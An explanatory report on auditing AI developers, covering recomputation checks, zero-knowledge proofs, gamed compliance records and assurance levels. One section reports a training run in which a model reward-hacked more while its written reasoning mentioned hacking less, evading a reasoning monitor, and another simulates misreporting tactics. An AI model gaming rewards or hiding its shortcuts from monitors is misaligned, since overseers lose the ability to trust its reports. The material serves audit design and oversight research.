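Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, and gets 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

AI chips add many numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they are handling, and the order can slightly change the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different outputs. In training, the small differences build up from step to step, so verifiers repeat short segments and accept results that match within a set tolerance.

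Su and colleagues set their tolerance by repeating honest training on ten types of chip, recording the largest differences and tripling them. They then applied tolerances set under one configuration to others, such as those with different data or chips. The check wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when an auditor checks many segments. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest segments, an auditor who recomputes 295 of them has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 0.055%, the chance is 15%. The audit contract should therefore not treat a single mismatch as proof of a violation. The auditor could first recompute the segment on the type of chip the developer used, where honest differences are usually smaller.

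### Checking the answers that users receive

Recomputation can also show whether users get the model that the auditor tested. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible token a score, adds random noise generated from a number called a seed, and picks the token with the highest result. An auditor with the approved model's weights, the recorded conversation and the seed can work out which token that model would have picked at each point. This takes less computing than writing the answer did, because the model can process a finished text all at once.

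Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides ran the same model. Where the tokens differ, their method measures how far the recorded token's score falls below the expected token's score. Rounding usually produces small gaps, and a different model or setting produces larger or more frequent ones. They average the gaps over many tokens and set the alarm threshold using honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

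With false alarms limited to 1%, the method almost perfectly distinguished an approved model from a heavily compressed copy after about 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. Detecting compression of the model's working memory alone took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A simpler check of how probable the answers were overall did hardly better than chance once the cheater had adjusted one setting to compensate for the compression.

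The method works less well when the auditor has to allow for several types of chip. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the answers when both sides used the same hardware, but not when the auditor had to allow for different chips. One software package, even when used honestly, also produced differences as large as those from the compressed working memory, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. An auditor must also choose which differences to accept, and should do so before seeing the developer's results.

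Recomputing a few answers is enough to expose a developer that gives everyone a cheaper model. If the developer uses the cheaper model for only one request in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that it answered, and enough tokens from each answer to recognise the cheaper model. The auditor should draw the requests from the log of ordinary use, because a developer could run the approved model only for requests that look like an audit.

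Developers could remove the need for a tolerance by making the model's answers exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles, including rounding, random seeds and the way systems group requests, and conclude that relatively simple methods can remove each of them. For example, whole-number arithmetic gives the same sum whatever order the numbers are added in. A cheat could then no longer exploit the tolerance, but the developer might have to change how it runs its product.

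### Proofs that keep the model secret

Anyone who repeats the work needs the model's weights and often its training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat the work and ideally report only whether it matched. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, removes the need for shared machines and reveals nothing about the secret inputs. The developer does extra work to produce the proof, and the auditor can check it quickly.

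Proving a whole training run this way is still impractical. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare their own system with earlier ones, including two called Kaizen and ZKAudit that prove individual training steps:

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
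| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Proving a million training steps one after another at Kaizen's speed would take 28 years, for a model far smaller than any current chatbot. Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. The developer prepares the commitment once for each model, which would take about half an hour for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proving times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, so a complete proof may take longer.

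For the assistant, such a proof could show the probability the committed model assigns to a refusal after each harmful request, without revealing the weights to the auditor. It would not show which data the developer used for training, or that customers receive the same model. The developer also sees the test texts after committing to a model, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version.

### Undeclared work and unsafe work

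Even if every repeated segment matches, the developer may have done other work that it didn't declare. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Compute accounting covers the data centres the auditor knows about, but finding hidden ones takes other sources, such as whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

A developer can also exaggerate its declared work to cover a secret project. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or add instructions it never executed to the recorded program. An auditor who repeated a segment would get the right result in both cases but overestimate how much computing the declared work had used. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs and for calculations that have no effect on the result.

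Recomputation also can't show that the declared work was safe. If a developer truthfully recorded that it had trained a model on instructions for making weapons, every recomputed segment would match the record. The auditor has to examine the data and test the resulting model separately, and could do both on the trusted machines that repeat the training. Recomputation helps by confirming that the developer used this data and this model.

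## What automatic records prevent and how they are gamed

Automatic recording makes it harder to falsify a figure, but people still have reasons to want a better one. They may do the unwanted thing where nothing records it, or choose which true facts to report. Studies of air pollution and trucking measured what happened when machines replaced handwritten reports. Two other sources, on social media platforms and AI training, show how a record that a computer produces daily can still mislead.

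### Automated air monitors in China

From about 2008 to 2012, Chinese cities had few air monitors and reported their own "blue sky days", on which pollution stayed below a cutoff. Ghanem and Zhang showed in 2014 that too many days were reported as just below this cutoff, according to a discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026). Between 2013 and 2015, China built a national network of about 1,500 automated stations in 367 cities.

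*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares cities' air pollution reports just before and just after each city switched to automated monitoring, which happened on different days. The switch would not change the air, so a sudden jump in reported pollution would point to the way people had been reporting it. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automated readings were correct, the old reports had given only about 74% of the true level.

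Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with worse air. New instruments might read higher than old ones even if everyone had been honest, but that would not easily explain why under-reporting was greater in poorer cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, so residents who relied on the false reports had probably been buying too little protection.

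In the running example, an engineer who types the result of each safety check into a spreadsheet could record a narrow failure as a pass. Release software that writes the result itself removes that opportunity. The effect can't be assumed to be the same size for AI developers, because nobody has measured how much they misreport by hand. Chinese cities also could not redefine a microgram of dust, whereas an AI developer usually owns the software that writes its log and chooses what counts as a harmful answer.

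The study's method may be more useful to an AI regulator than its result. A regulator could introduce automatic logging for different products on different dates and look for a jump in reported failures at each switch. An auditor can also check old results for bunching just above the pass mark. Suppose the assistant needs 490 refusals out of 500 to pass. If 80 changes scored 490 or 491 and only five scored 488 or 489, someone may have adjusted results or repeated failed runs until one passed. A developer that repairs failing changes and tests them again would produce the same pattern if it kept only the final scores, so the auditor needs the score of every run.

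Automation did not end under-reporting in China. According to the slides, *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* traces later under-reporting to a reform that led to procurement ties with those who ran the monitors. The same could happen if an outside company ran an AI developer's recorder and also hoped to sell the developer computing power or security software. An audit contract should require that company to disclose all its business with the developer.

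### Electronic logs in American trucks

US rules limit how long truck drivers may work. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. From December 18, 2017, the Department of Transportation required nearly all large trucks to carry an electronic device that records working hours and is hard to manipulate. In 2015 the department estimated that the requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

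Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, examined four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Eight of the largest trucking companies had installed monitoring devices years before a new federal rule required them, so the rule changed little for these companies. The researchers used them as a control group for smaller companies, which had mostly waited until the rule forced them to act. The University of Arkansas summarises the study in *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

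The devices reduced violations of the working-hours rules, as intended. Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations after the change. Supply Chain Dive reports that, in an early version of the study, the overall share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the rule to 3.8% under light enforcement, then to 2.5% under strict enforcement.

But the same single-truck companies had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Drivers who could no longer hide extra hours seem to have tried to cover the same distance in less time, as Balthrop suggests in the university's *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. The researchers call this offence displacement, meaning people break the monitored rule less and an unmonitored one more.

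The evidence on crashes is weaker. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes rose 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for companies with two to 20 trucks. The summary of the published study says only that small companies' crashes did not fall and may have risen. That is still a poor result for a rule meant to prevent crashes, but the eight control companies differ from a driver who owns one truck, so other pressures on small firms in 2018 could have contributed to any increase.

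Suppose a log records whether each change to an AI assistant passed a safety check before release. A team facing a deadline could avoid some of these checks while the log stayed accurate and showed perfect compliance. It could combine 20 small edits into one change, which needs only one check but makes it harder to find out which edit caused a fault. It could also move an instruction from the system prompt, where editing it counts as a change, to a document that the assistant looks up, where editing it may not.

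Exemptions give firms another way to avoid automatic records. Trucks with engines from before 2000 don't need the device, and the researchers suggested studying whether some firms use old trucks to avoid it. Similarly, a logging rule that exempts research models could encourage a developer to keep calling a model "research" while hundreds of employees use it for ordinary work.

How much work people hide probably depends on how much the rule burdens them. A driver paid by the mile loses income with every hour off the road, and software can't prevent that loss. Engineers gain little by avoiding the assistant's safety check if it takes 20 minutes and starts automatically, but they gain a lot if it takes a week. An auditor should therefore ask how long the check delays a typical release, and look harder for workarounds when the delay is long.

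Scott and his colleagues could detect the shift only because police inspections and crash reports exist independently of the device. The assistant's auditor needs similar measurements from outside the log, such as the rate of dangerous answers to questions sent from ordinary customer accounts. It should start collecting them before the logging rule takes effect, as a baseline. The log can also provide hints. If the number of logged changes falls from 1,000 a year to 600 while engineers edit as much code as before, the auditor should find out why.

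### Platforms' reports about their own moderation

The database of moderation decisions that the EU's Digital Services Act requires is probably the largest public experiment with continuous compliance records. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days, from September 25, 2023 to January 2, 2024. They compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports under the same law. Because the platforms produced both sources, agreement wouldn't prove either right, but a contradiction means that at least one is wrong or that they define something differently.

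Most of the contradictions concerned automation:

| Platform | Entries in the database | The platform's own transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No use of automation in any entry | Automation in 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automatic | 45% of removals automatic |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 93.9% of removed content removed automatically |
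| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | 98.4% of removed content removed automatically |
| LinkedIn | Software detected 85% of the violating content | Software detected 99% of it |

X's entries were odd in other ways. According to the database, X made every decision on the day the user posted the content, without any automation. The database also listed 99.8% of the decisions under "synthetic media", a category meant for things like AI-generated images, but in X's report the most common reason for acting on content was violent speech.

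X also submitted only 466,400 entries in the 100 days, although its report listed 2.05 million actions in 54 days, some of them before the database opened. An exemption in the Digital Services Act may explain the gap. The Act requires no statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and about 1.89 million of the actions were against accounts for spam and platform manipulation. If the exemption covered all of those, the report would contain only about 160,000 relevant actions, and the number of entries would not look low. But the exemption can't explain why X reported automation in one place and denied it in the other.

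Other inconsistencies also have plausible innocent explanations. Snapchat credited a few hundred reports of illegal content to "Trusted Flaggers", organisations that EU authorities appoint, before the authorities had appointed any. Snapchat turned out to have an internal programme with the same name. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may have considered none of its decisions fully automated because people check how accurate its moderation software is. The database's instructions defined "fully automated" as a decision process without human intervention but didn't say where that process begins. Trujillo and colleagues think Meta chose the wrong answer, because no person took part in the individual decisions, but also blame the definition.

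These comparisons therefore show that records are unreliable, but not that anyone meant to deceive. Burnat and Davidson make the same point about the study in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*. To prove intent, an investigator would need internal messages or testimony, like the evidence that exposed KPMG's use of leaked inspection lists. Without proving intent, an auditor can still ask the company to explain a contradiction and correct whichever source is wrong.

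Platforms also left out a lot of information without breaking any rule. None of the eight gave the language of the content, although a platform that sells targeted advertising usually knows it. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms skipped this field because it was optional. About 83% of YouTube's entries had a keyword for the violation, but it was always "other". LinkedIn and Pinterest always gave the type of content as "other".

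The EU has since standardised the transparency reports with official templates and binding instructions, as *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes. But according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), Trujillo and colleagues later found that platforms still follow different procedures, and again recommended making more fields mandatory.

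These mistakes could easily recur in an AI log. Suppose the log has a field for whether a person approved each change, and a manager has approved a rule that lets small edits go live automatically. One team might enter "yes" because a person approved the rule, while another enters "no" because nobody looked at the edit. The audit contract should settle such cases with worked examples, make every important field mandatory, and limit how often staff can choose "other". The auditor can then compare the log with the developer's other disclosures, such as its published model reports and its summaries to state officials. This takes little effort, and the platforms' example suggests that it will reveal discrepancies.

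### Five ways to make a report look better

Trujillo and colleagues could compare only what platforms had published. Burnat and Davidson instead simulated an organisation that deliberately misreports, to see which audit rules would detect the misreporting. Their simulation has 12 rounds, numbered 0 to 11, representing six years of half-yearly reports. In each round the organisation reports a percentage and the number of cases behind it. For the assistant, the percentage could be the share of difficult requests it handled correctly. The true figure starts at 50% in most runs and drifts up or down by about two percentage points per round.

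The organisation can use one of five tactics:

- Under *delay*, it reports the true figure from two rounds earlier. The assistant's developer would submit last year's result as this year's.
- With a *fixed bias*, it adds five percentage points to the truth every time, for instance by always counting half-refusals as refusals.
- With a *choice of definition*, it calculates the figure in five defensible ways each round and reports the highest. The five results scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of four points.
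- By *shrinking the evidence base*, it responds to a true figure below 40% by reporting on only 100 cases instead of 1,000, and adds five points.
- With *honesty only on audited rounds*, it reports the truth when it knows the auditor will check and adds five points in every other round.

On an audited round the auditor learns the true figure and compares it with the report. Some difference is normal if the report comes from a sample, so the auditor raises an alarm only when the difference is larger than

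1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula gives the usual 95% error band, where p is the reported share and n is the number of cases. At a reported share of 50%, the band is 3.1 points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. A five-point misstatement therefore triggers an alarm in a report on 1,000 cases but falls within the band in a report on 100. Setting the band to five points gives n = 384, so a misstatement of that size can go undetected in any report on 384 cases or fewer.

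Burnat and Davidson tried each tactic against five audit policies. Three policies only set which rounds are audited: round 5 alone, every third round, or four rounds drawn at random in advance. The other two add a remedy to the schedule. One audits every third round and also raises an alarm if a report covers fewer than 500 cases. The other schedules audits in rounds 4 and 8, but switches to auditing every round after it detects a gap of more than four points. The table gives the average round of the first alarm over 30 runs, with a run without an alarm counted as round 12. For the shrinking tactic, the true figure starts at 30% so that the organisation uses the tactic in every round.

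| Tactic | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds, announced | Minimum of 500 cases | Escalation after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Fixed bias | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Choice of definition | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Shrinking the evidence base | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Honesty only on audited rounds | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

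Every audit with 1,000 cases catches a fixed bias. Choosing the best of five definitions inflates the report by about 4.5 points on average, nearly as much as the fixed bias, even though each definition is defensible and unbiased on its own. This inflation varies from round to round and sometimes falls inside the error band, so the first alarm comes slightly later than with a fixed bias. The simplest defence is to make the developer choose its definition before seeing the data.

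Delayed reporting is harder to notice because the true figure rarely changes much in two rounds. By a rough calculation, only about one audit in four would find a gap outside the band. Delay also gains the developer little here, since old figures are as likely to be worse as better. A developer whose assistant was getting steadily less safe would benefit more, because last year's figure would always be better than this year's. An auditor can prevent this by requiring each report to name the model version and the dates of the underlying cases.

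Shrinking the evidence base can also hide poor performance in a way the error band doesn't measure. If a developer reports on 100 of 1,000 cases, the report provides no information about the other 900. The assistant might have done worst on those cases, which could be the ones in a particular language or from business customers. The auditor should ask how many cases there were in total, how many are in the report, and why each of the others was excluded.

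### Keeping the schedule private

No policy in the table catches an organisation that knows which rounds will be audited and reports honestly only in those. Announcing four random rounds in advance is no better than announcing every third one. Even the escalation policy fails, because the organisation reports honestly in rounds 4 and 8, so the auditor never sees the gap that would trigger more audits.

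Burnat and Davidson then kept the random draw private, so the organisation knew only that the auditor would choose four rounds. They tested two substitute tactics. An organisation that added five points in every round set off the first alarm in round 1.3 on average. One that guessed which four rounds the auditor would choose, and was honest only in those, did so in round 2.1. The auditor caught both tactics in all 30 runs.

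It isn't surprising that the auditor caught the guesser every time. The guesser escapes only if its four guesses exactly match the auditor's four choices, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12. A more careful organisation that misreported in only one round would escape two times out of three, because the auditor checks only four of the 12 rounds. A secret draw therefore helps, but it can't reliably catch one brief misstatement. An arrangement like the IAEA's mailbox would give the same protection as a secret draw, since the developer would submit each report before the auditor drew the ones to verify.

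### What the two remedies cost

A minimum sample size is the only policy that stopped the shrinking tactic. At 500 cases the error band is 4.4 points, so a five-point misstatement falls outside it. However, the rule flags developers that have few cases as well as those that hide them. A specialised version of the assistant used by 300 hospital staff might never produce 500 relevant cases, and would then set off an alarm in every audit.

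The auditor could make an exception for small products and combine several reports on each one. If each report covers 100 cases, four together cover 400, and the band for their average shrinks to 4.9 points, just narrow enough to detect a steady bias of five points. Collecting the data takes four rounds, though, and a developer shouldn't be able to qualify for the exception by splitting a large product into small ones.

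Escalation concentrates the auditor's effort on an organisation that has already given grounds for suspicion. Against a fixed bias, the first alarm came two rounds later than with an audit every third round, because escalation started with fewer audits. The auditor then checked every remaining round, so four misstated reports went unexamined instead of eight. Against the shrinking tactic, the five-point gap triggered the extra audits, but none of them raised an alarm because the gap still lay within the band for 100 cases. Combining escalation with a minimum sample size would address the problem of samples that are too small.

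Escalation can also burden honest developers. Chance alone produces a gap of more than four points about 1% of the time with 1,000 cases, but about 42% of the time with 100, so a small, honest developer would soon face constant audits. The threshold for escalation should therefore depend on the number of cases, as the error band does.

Even without these remedies, repeated checks produce false alarms. Burnat and Davidson tested an honest organisation whose reports contained only ordinary sampling error. Each audit raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, and 16.5% of honest organisations had at least one false alarm over four regular audits. Widening the band to allow for four tests cut that share to 4%, but delayed the first alarm against the choice of definition from round 2.7 to round 4.2. The narrower band is acceptable if the auditor responds to an alarm by asking questions, but an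 auditor who imposes a fine after a single alarm needs the wider one.

The simulation uses no data from real companies. Burnat and Davidson chose a five-point bias and a tenfold drop in sample size partly because these values make the tactics work, so the results don't show how often anyone uses them. The simulated auditor also learns the true figure without error, which no real auditor can do. The simulated organisation earns no profits, pays no fines and doesn't change its tactic after an alarm, so the simulation can't show which tactic a rational company would choose. It is best used for testing an audit plan before signing the contract, because a plan that misses a tactic under these favourable conditions will probably miss it in practice.

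### When someone scores the record

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors value this text because plans to cheat on a task often appear in it. But it is an unusual operational record because training can change how the model writes it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

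The shortcuts are what researchers call reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. A model might, for example, write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage:

| Measure | Change during training |
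|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% refers to words, not shortcuts. Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for such words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

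As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 89 and leaving 11 unmentioned. If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. The number it mentioned would then have fallen by only about 10%, while the number it left unmentioned would have quadrupled. Hacking-related words fell by much more than 10%, which suggests that even when the model mentioned a shortcut, it used less revealing language.

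Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. Both runs were small, and Google did not use the model from the penalised run in any product. The exact percentages could be quite different for a larger model or another kind of task, but the direction of the change is easy to explain. Training rewarded the model for reasoning that didn't look like cheating, and the model could produce such reasoning while still cheating.

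An auditor who wants to rely on a model's reasoning therefore has to find out whether anything in training scored it. A written policy against scoring the reasoning is not enough, because it can happen by accident, as it did at Google. The auditor should ask what text each grading program received during training and check a sample of the actual inputs. If they included the reasoning, a lack of suspicious passages in it is weak evidence of good behaviour. The auditor then has to examine what the model did, for instance by looking for solutions that pass the tests without solving the problem.

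When a monitor finds a bad plan in a model's reasoning, the developer may be tempted to train the model not to write such plans. This would produce a cleaner record but might leave the behaviour in place. It is safer to repair the test that the model exploited, or to penalise the shortcut based only on the finished work. The model might still learn to hide its shortcuts better, so the auditor should keep some checks that the developer never uses for training.

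People respond to scoring as well. Suppose engineers at the assistant's developer lose part of their bonus each time the log shows them switching off the filter. They might switch it off less often, but they could also leave the entry out. The audit contract can make the expected penalty for hiding an override larger than the penalty for logging it. If random checks have a 56% chance of finding an unlogged change that lasts five days, the penalty for a missing entry has to be more than 1.8 times the penalty for a logged one. If overrides are sometimes justified, as when the filter blocks emergency medical advice, the simplest solution is not to penalize logged overrides.

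## Dividing the work between inspections and records

The right method for checking a claim depends on how fast what is being checked changes, whether a program can measure it, how rare and severe a failure would be, and how far the auditor can trust the developer. For example, a log can show within minutes that a change to an AI system went live without a safety test, but an auditor has to visit and ask whether managers read the test results before approving a release.

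### Matching each claim to a method

Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of a company at the pace it changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would cover settings and model behaviour, which can change at any time.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives a similar order for how long findings stay valid. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, partly because people keep discovering new ways around its refusals. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who can stop a release last longest. The paper also rates governance audits as the cheapest, so a yearly governance audit is good value. But a new executive can start to ignore rules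 that have stayed the same for years, so the auditor should also return after a change of leadership.

Watching ordinary use is not enough to assess rare and severe failures. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, splits expected harm into the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm despite the safeguards, and the severity of that harm. Each part needs different evidence. Suppose the model behind the assistant writes a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses, and the filter misses one such answer in 100. A dangerous answer then reaches a user once in ten million uses. An auditor who sampled only what users saw would need about 30 million uses for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor instead fed 1,000 dangerous answers directly into the filter, it would miss about ten.

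Srivastava also classifies a consequence as high before taking any safeguard into account. Under that rule, a developer can't exempt the assistant from strict testing for weapons advice by pointing to its filter, whose reliability is itself in question. Srivastava has not tested whether the method as a whole leads to better decisions.

If a program can check a claim, the developer might as well record every case, but people have to examine a smaller number of cases closely when the claim needs judgement.

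Distrust changes who has to produce the evidence. An auditor who trusts the developer can read its dashboard, while one who doesn't needs reruns, data from suppliers and visits without notice. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For the assistant, the four considerations lead to choices like these:

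| Claim | Main method | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Every change passed the safety check before release | A complete log with automatic flags | Reruns of a random sample; comparison of live settings with the log |
| The assistant seldom gives bad medical advice | Grading a random sample of real conversations | Users' complaints |
| The assistant refuses requests for help with weapons | Deliberate tests after each change to the model or filter | Questions from ordinary customer accounts |
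| The developer has no undeclared large model | Compute accounting | Interviews and whistleblower reports |
| Managers will delay an unsafe release | Interviews and past release decisions, once or twice a year | A review after each serious incident |

Srivastava's method includes four activities that the phrase "continuous assurance" can blur together. In a *review*, someone reconsiders the evidence on a set date. In *monitoring*, people watch for trouble as the system runs, most closely where the consequences would be worst. In a *challenge*, an independent person tries to make a safeguard fail. A *reassessment* follows a change that undermines earlier evidence. A developer that only monitors may see no alarms for a year and not know whether the assistant is safe or the alarm is broken. A challenge, such as planting a dangerous request, would show which is true. The auditor should schedule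 challenges because nothing else will prompt them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. Each level includes the access of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What it cannot detect | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to versions of one system; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already possible in January 2026 |
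| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their parameters; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception through compromised monitors or hardware, or collusion between parties | Possibly early 2027 |
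| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to the designers; undiscovered flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Even so, any developer large enough to fall under the Illinois audit rule could easily afford AAL-2, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

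AAL-4 combines the two methods. Tamper-evident logs cover the developer's whole infrastructure, and inspectors make regular unannounced visits, interview staff at short notice and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn a reward for reporting computing power missing from the accounts. The logs cover the long periods between visits, and the inspectors can look for machines that send no logs. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 to verify, for example, an agreement between the United States and China, where each side must assume that the other will try to cheat.

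Readers of an audit report should look for the assumptions behind its assurance level. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Even an auditor who received every log a developer has could provide only limited assurance if they took the developer's word for what the logs cover.

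The readiness date for AAL-2 has passed, and apparently no auditor has publicly issued a report at that level. Reaching AAL-2 depended on standard methods and agreed ways to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were still no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. Several engagements that began that autumn are long enough to count as AAL-2, but they give evaluators access only to selected subjects.

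The dates for the two higher levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon, and some have. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. Secure testing is one component of AAL-3, which also requires multi-year authority to examine any part of the company. No developer seems close to granting that, so early 2027 now looks too optimistic.

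### When a finding expires

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, which they can rely on for up to a year. Facchini found that GPT-4.1's bias had shifted after a year, so that period may be too long for rented language models. Facchini also compared the four original models with the successors their providers offered, and tested whether the bias depended on the start-up's industry.

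The preference for founders from elite universities persisted as models were replaced. In the last round of audits, in October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches and found the preference in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from one model. But the size of the preference varied between models and their successors, and in one case it shifted from how much money a founder received to whether the founder received any.

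Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares this bias, probably because developers train them on similar data, while a measurement applies to only one model. An auditor could therefore keep the warning that such models favour elite universities and discard last year's figure. This may not work for properties that developers deliberately change. An auditor who finds that the assistant refuses weapons requests learns little about its successor, because the developer may have retrained the successor to refuse less often.

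The audited company may not control when a finding stops being valid. Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from *product drift*, in which it replaces or withdraws the model. Providers promise between zero and six months' notice of such changes, in documents they can edit. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider did not give the promised notice. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes and a version label on every answer. If the assistant runs on a rented model, its developer needs both in the contract with the supplier.

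Brundage and colleagues propose a live certificate, which lists the conditions it depends on and drops to a lower status when one of them changes. If every change to the system cancelled the certificate, it would be useless to a developer that makes 1,000 changes a quarter, because it would be cancelled about every two hours. Srivastava addresses this by attaching an exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of dependencies to each piece of evidence. Loosening a filter would then invalidate the results of a test of dangerous requests, but not an interview about who can stop a release.

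But the list of dependencies can be wrong. An auditor might record that the refusal test depends on the model, the system prompt and the filter, and overlook a new search tool that brings dangerous instructions into the conversation. The expiry date limits the damage from such mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists new tools, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) and specialised retraining among the changes that call for new tests. It also lists outside events, such as the discovery of a new way around safeguards, so a finding can expire even if the developer has changed nothing.

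An auditor can publish its reviews in a way that shows which version of a company's argument each opinion covers. METR (2026), for example, assessed a section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised to publish another if the final wording affected its opinion.

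### Evaluators who work inside the developer

A third arrangement, between the visit and the data feed, is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. An embedded evaluator who sees an odd log entry can ask the engineer about it the same day, while a visiting auditor might find the entry months later, when nobody remembers the reason for it.

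Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is insufficient. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring, and models may recognise tests. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the argument, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute. A test of the final version can't show what an earlier version did on the company's computers.

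In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, called for embedded evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Under Apollo's principles, evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions about development.

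More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

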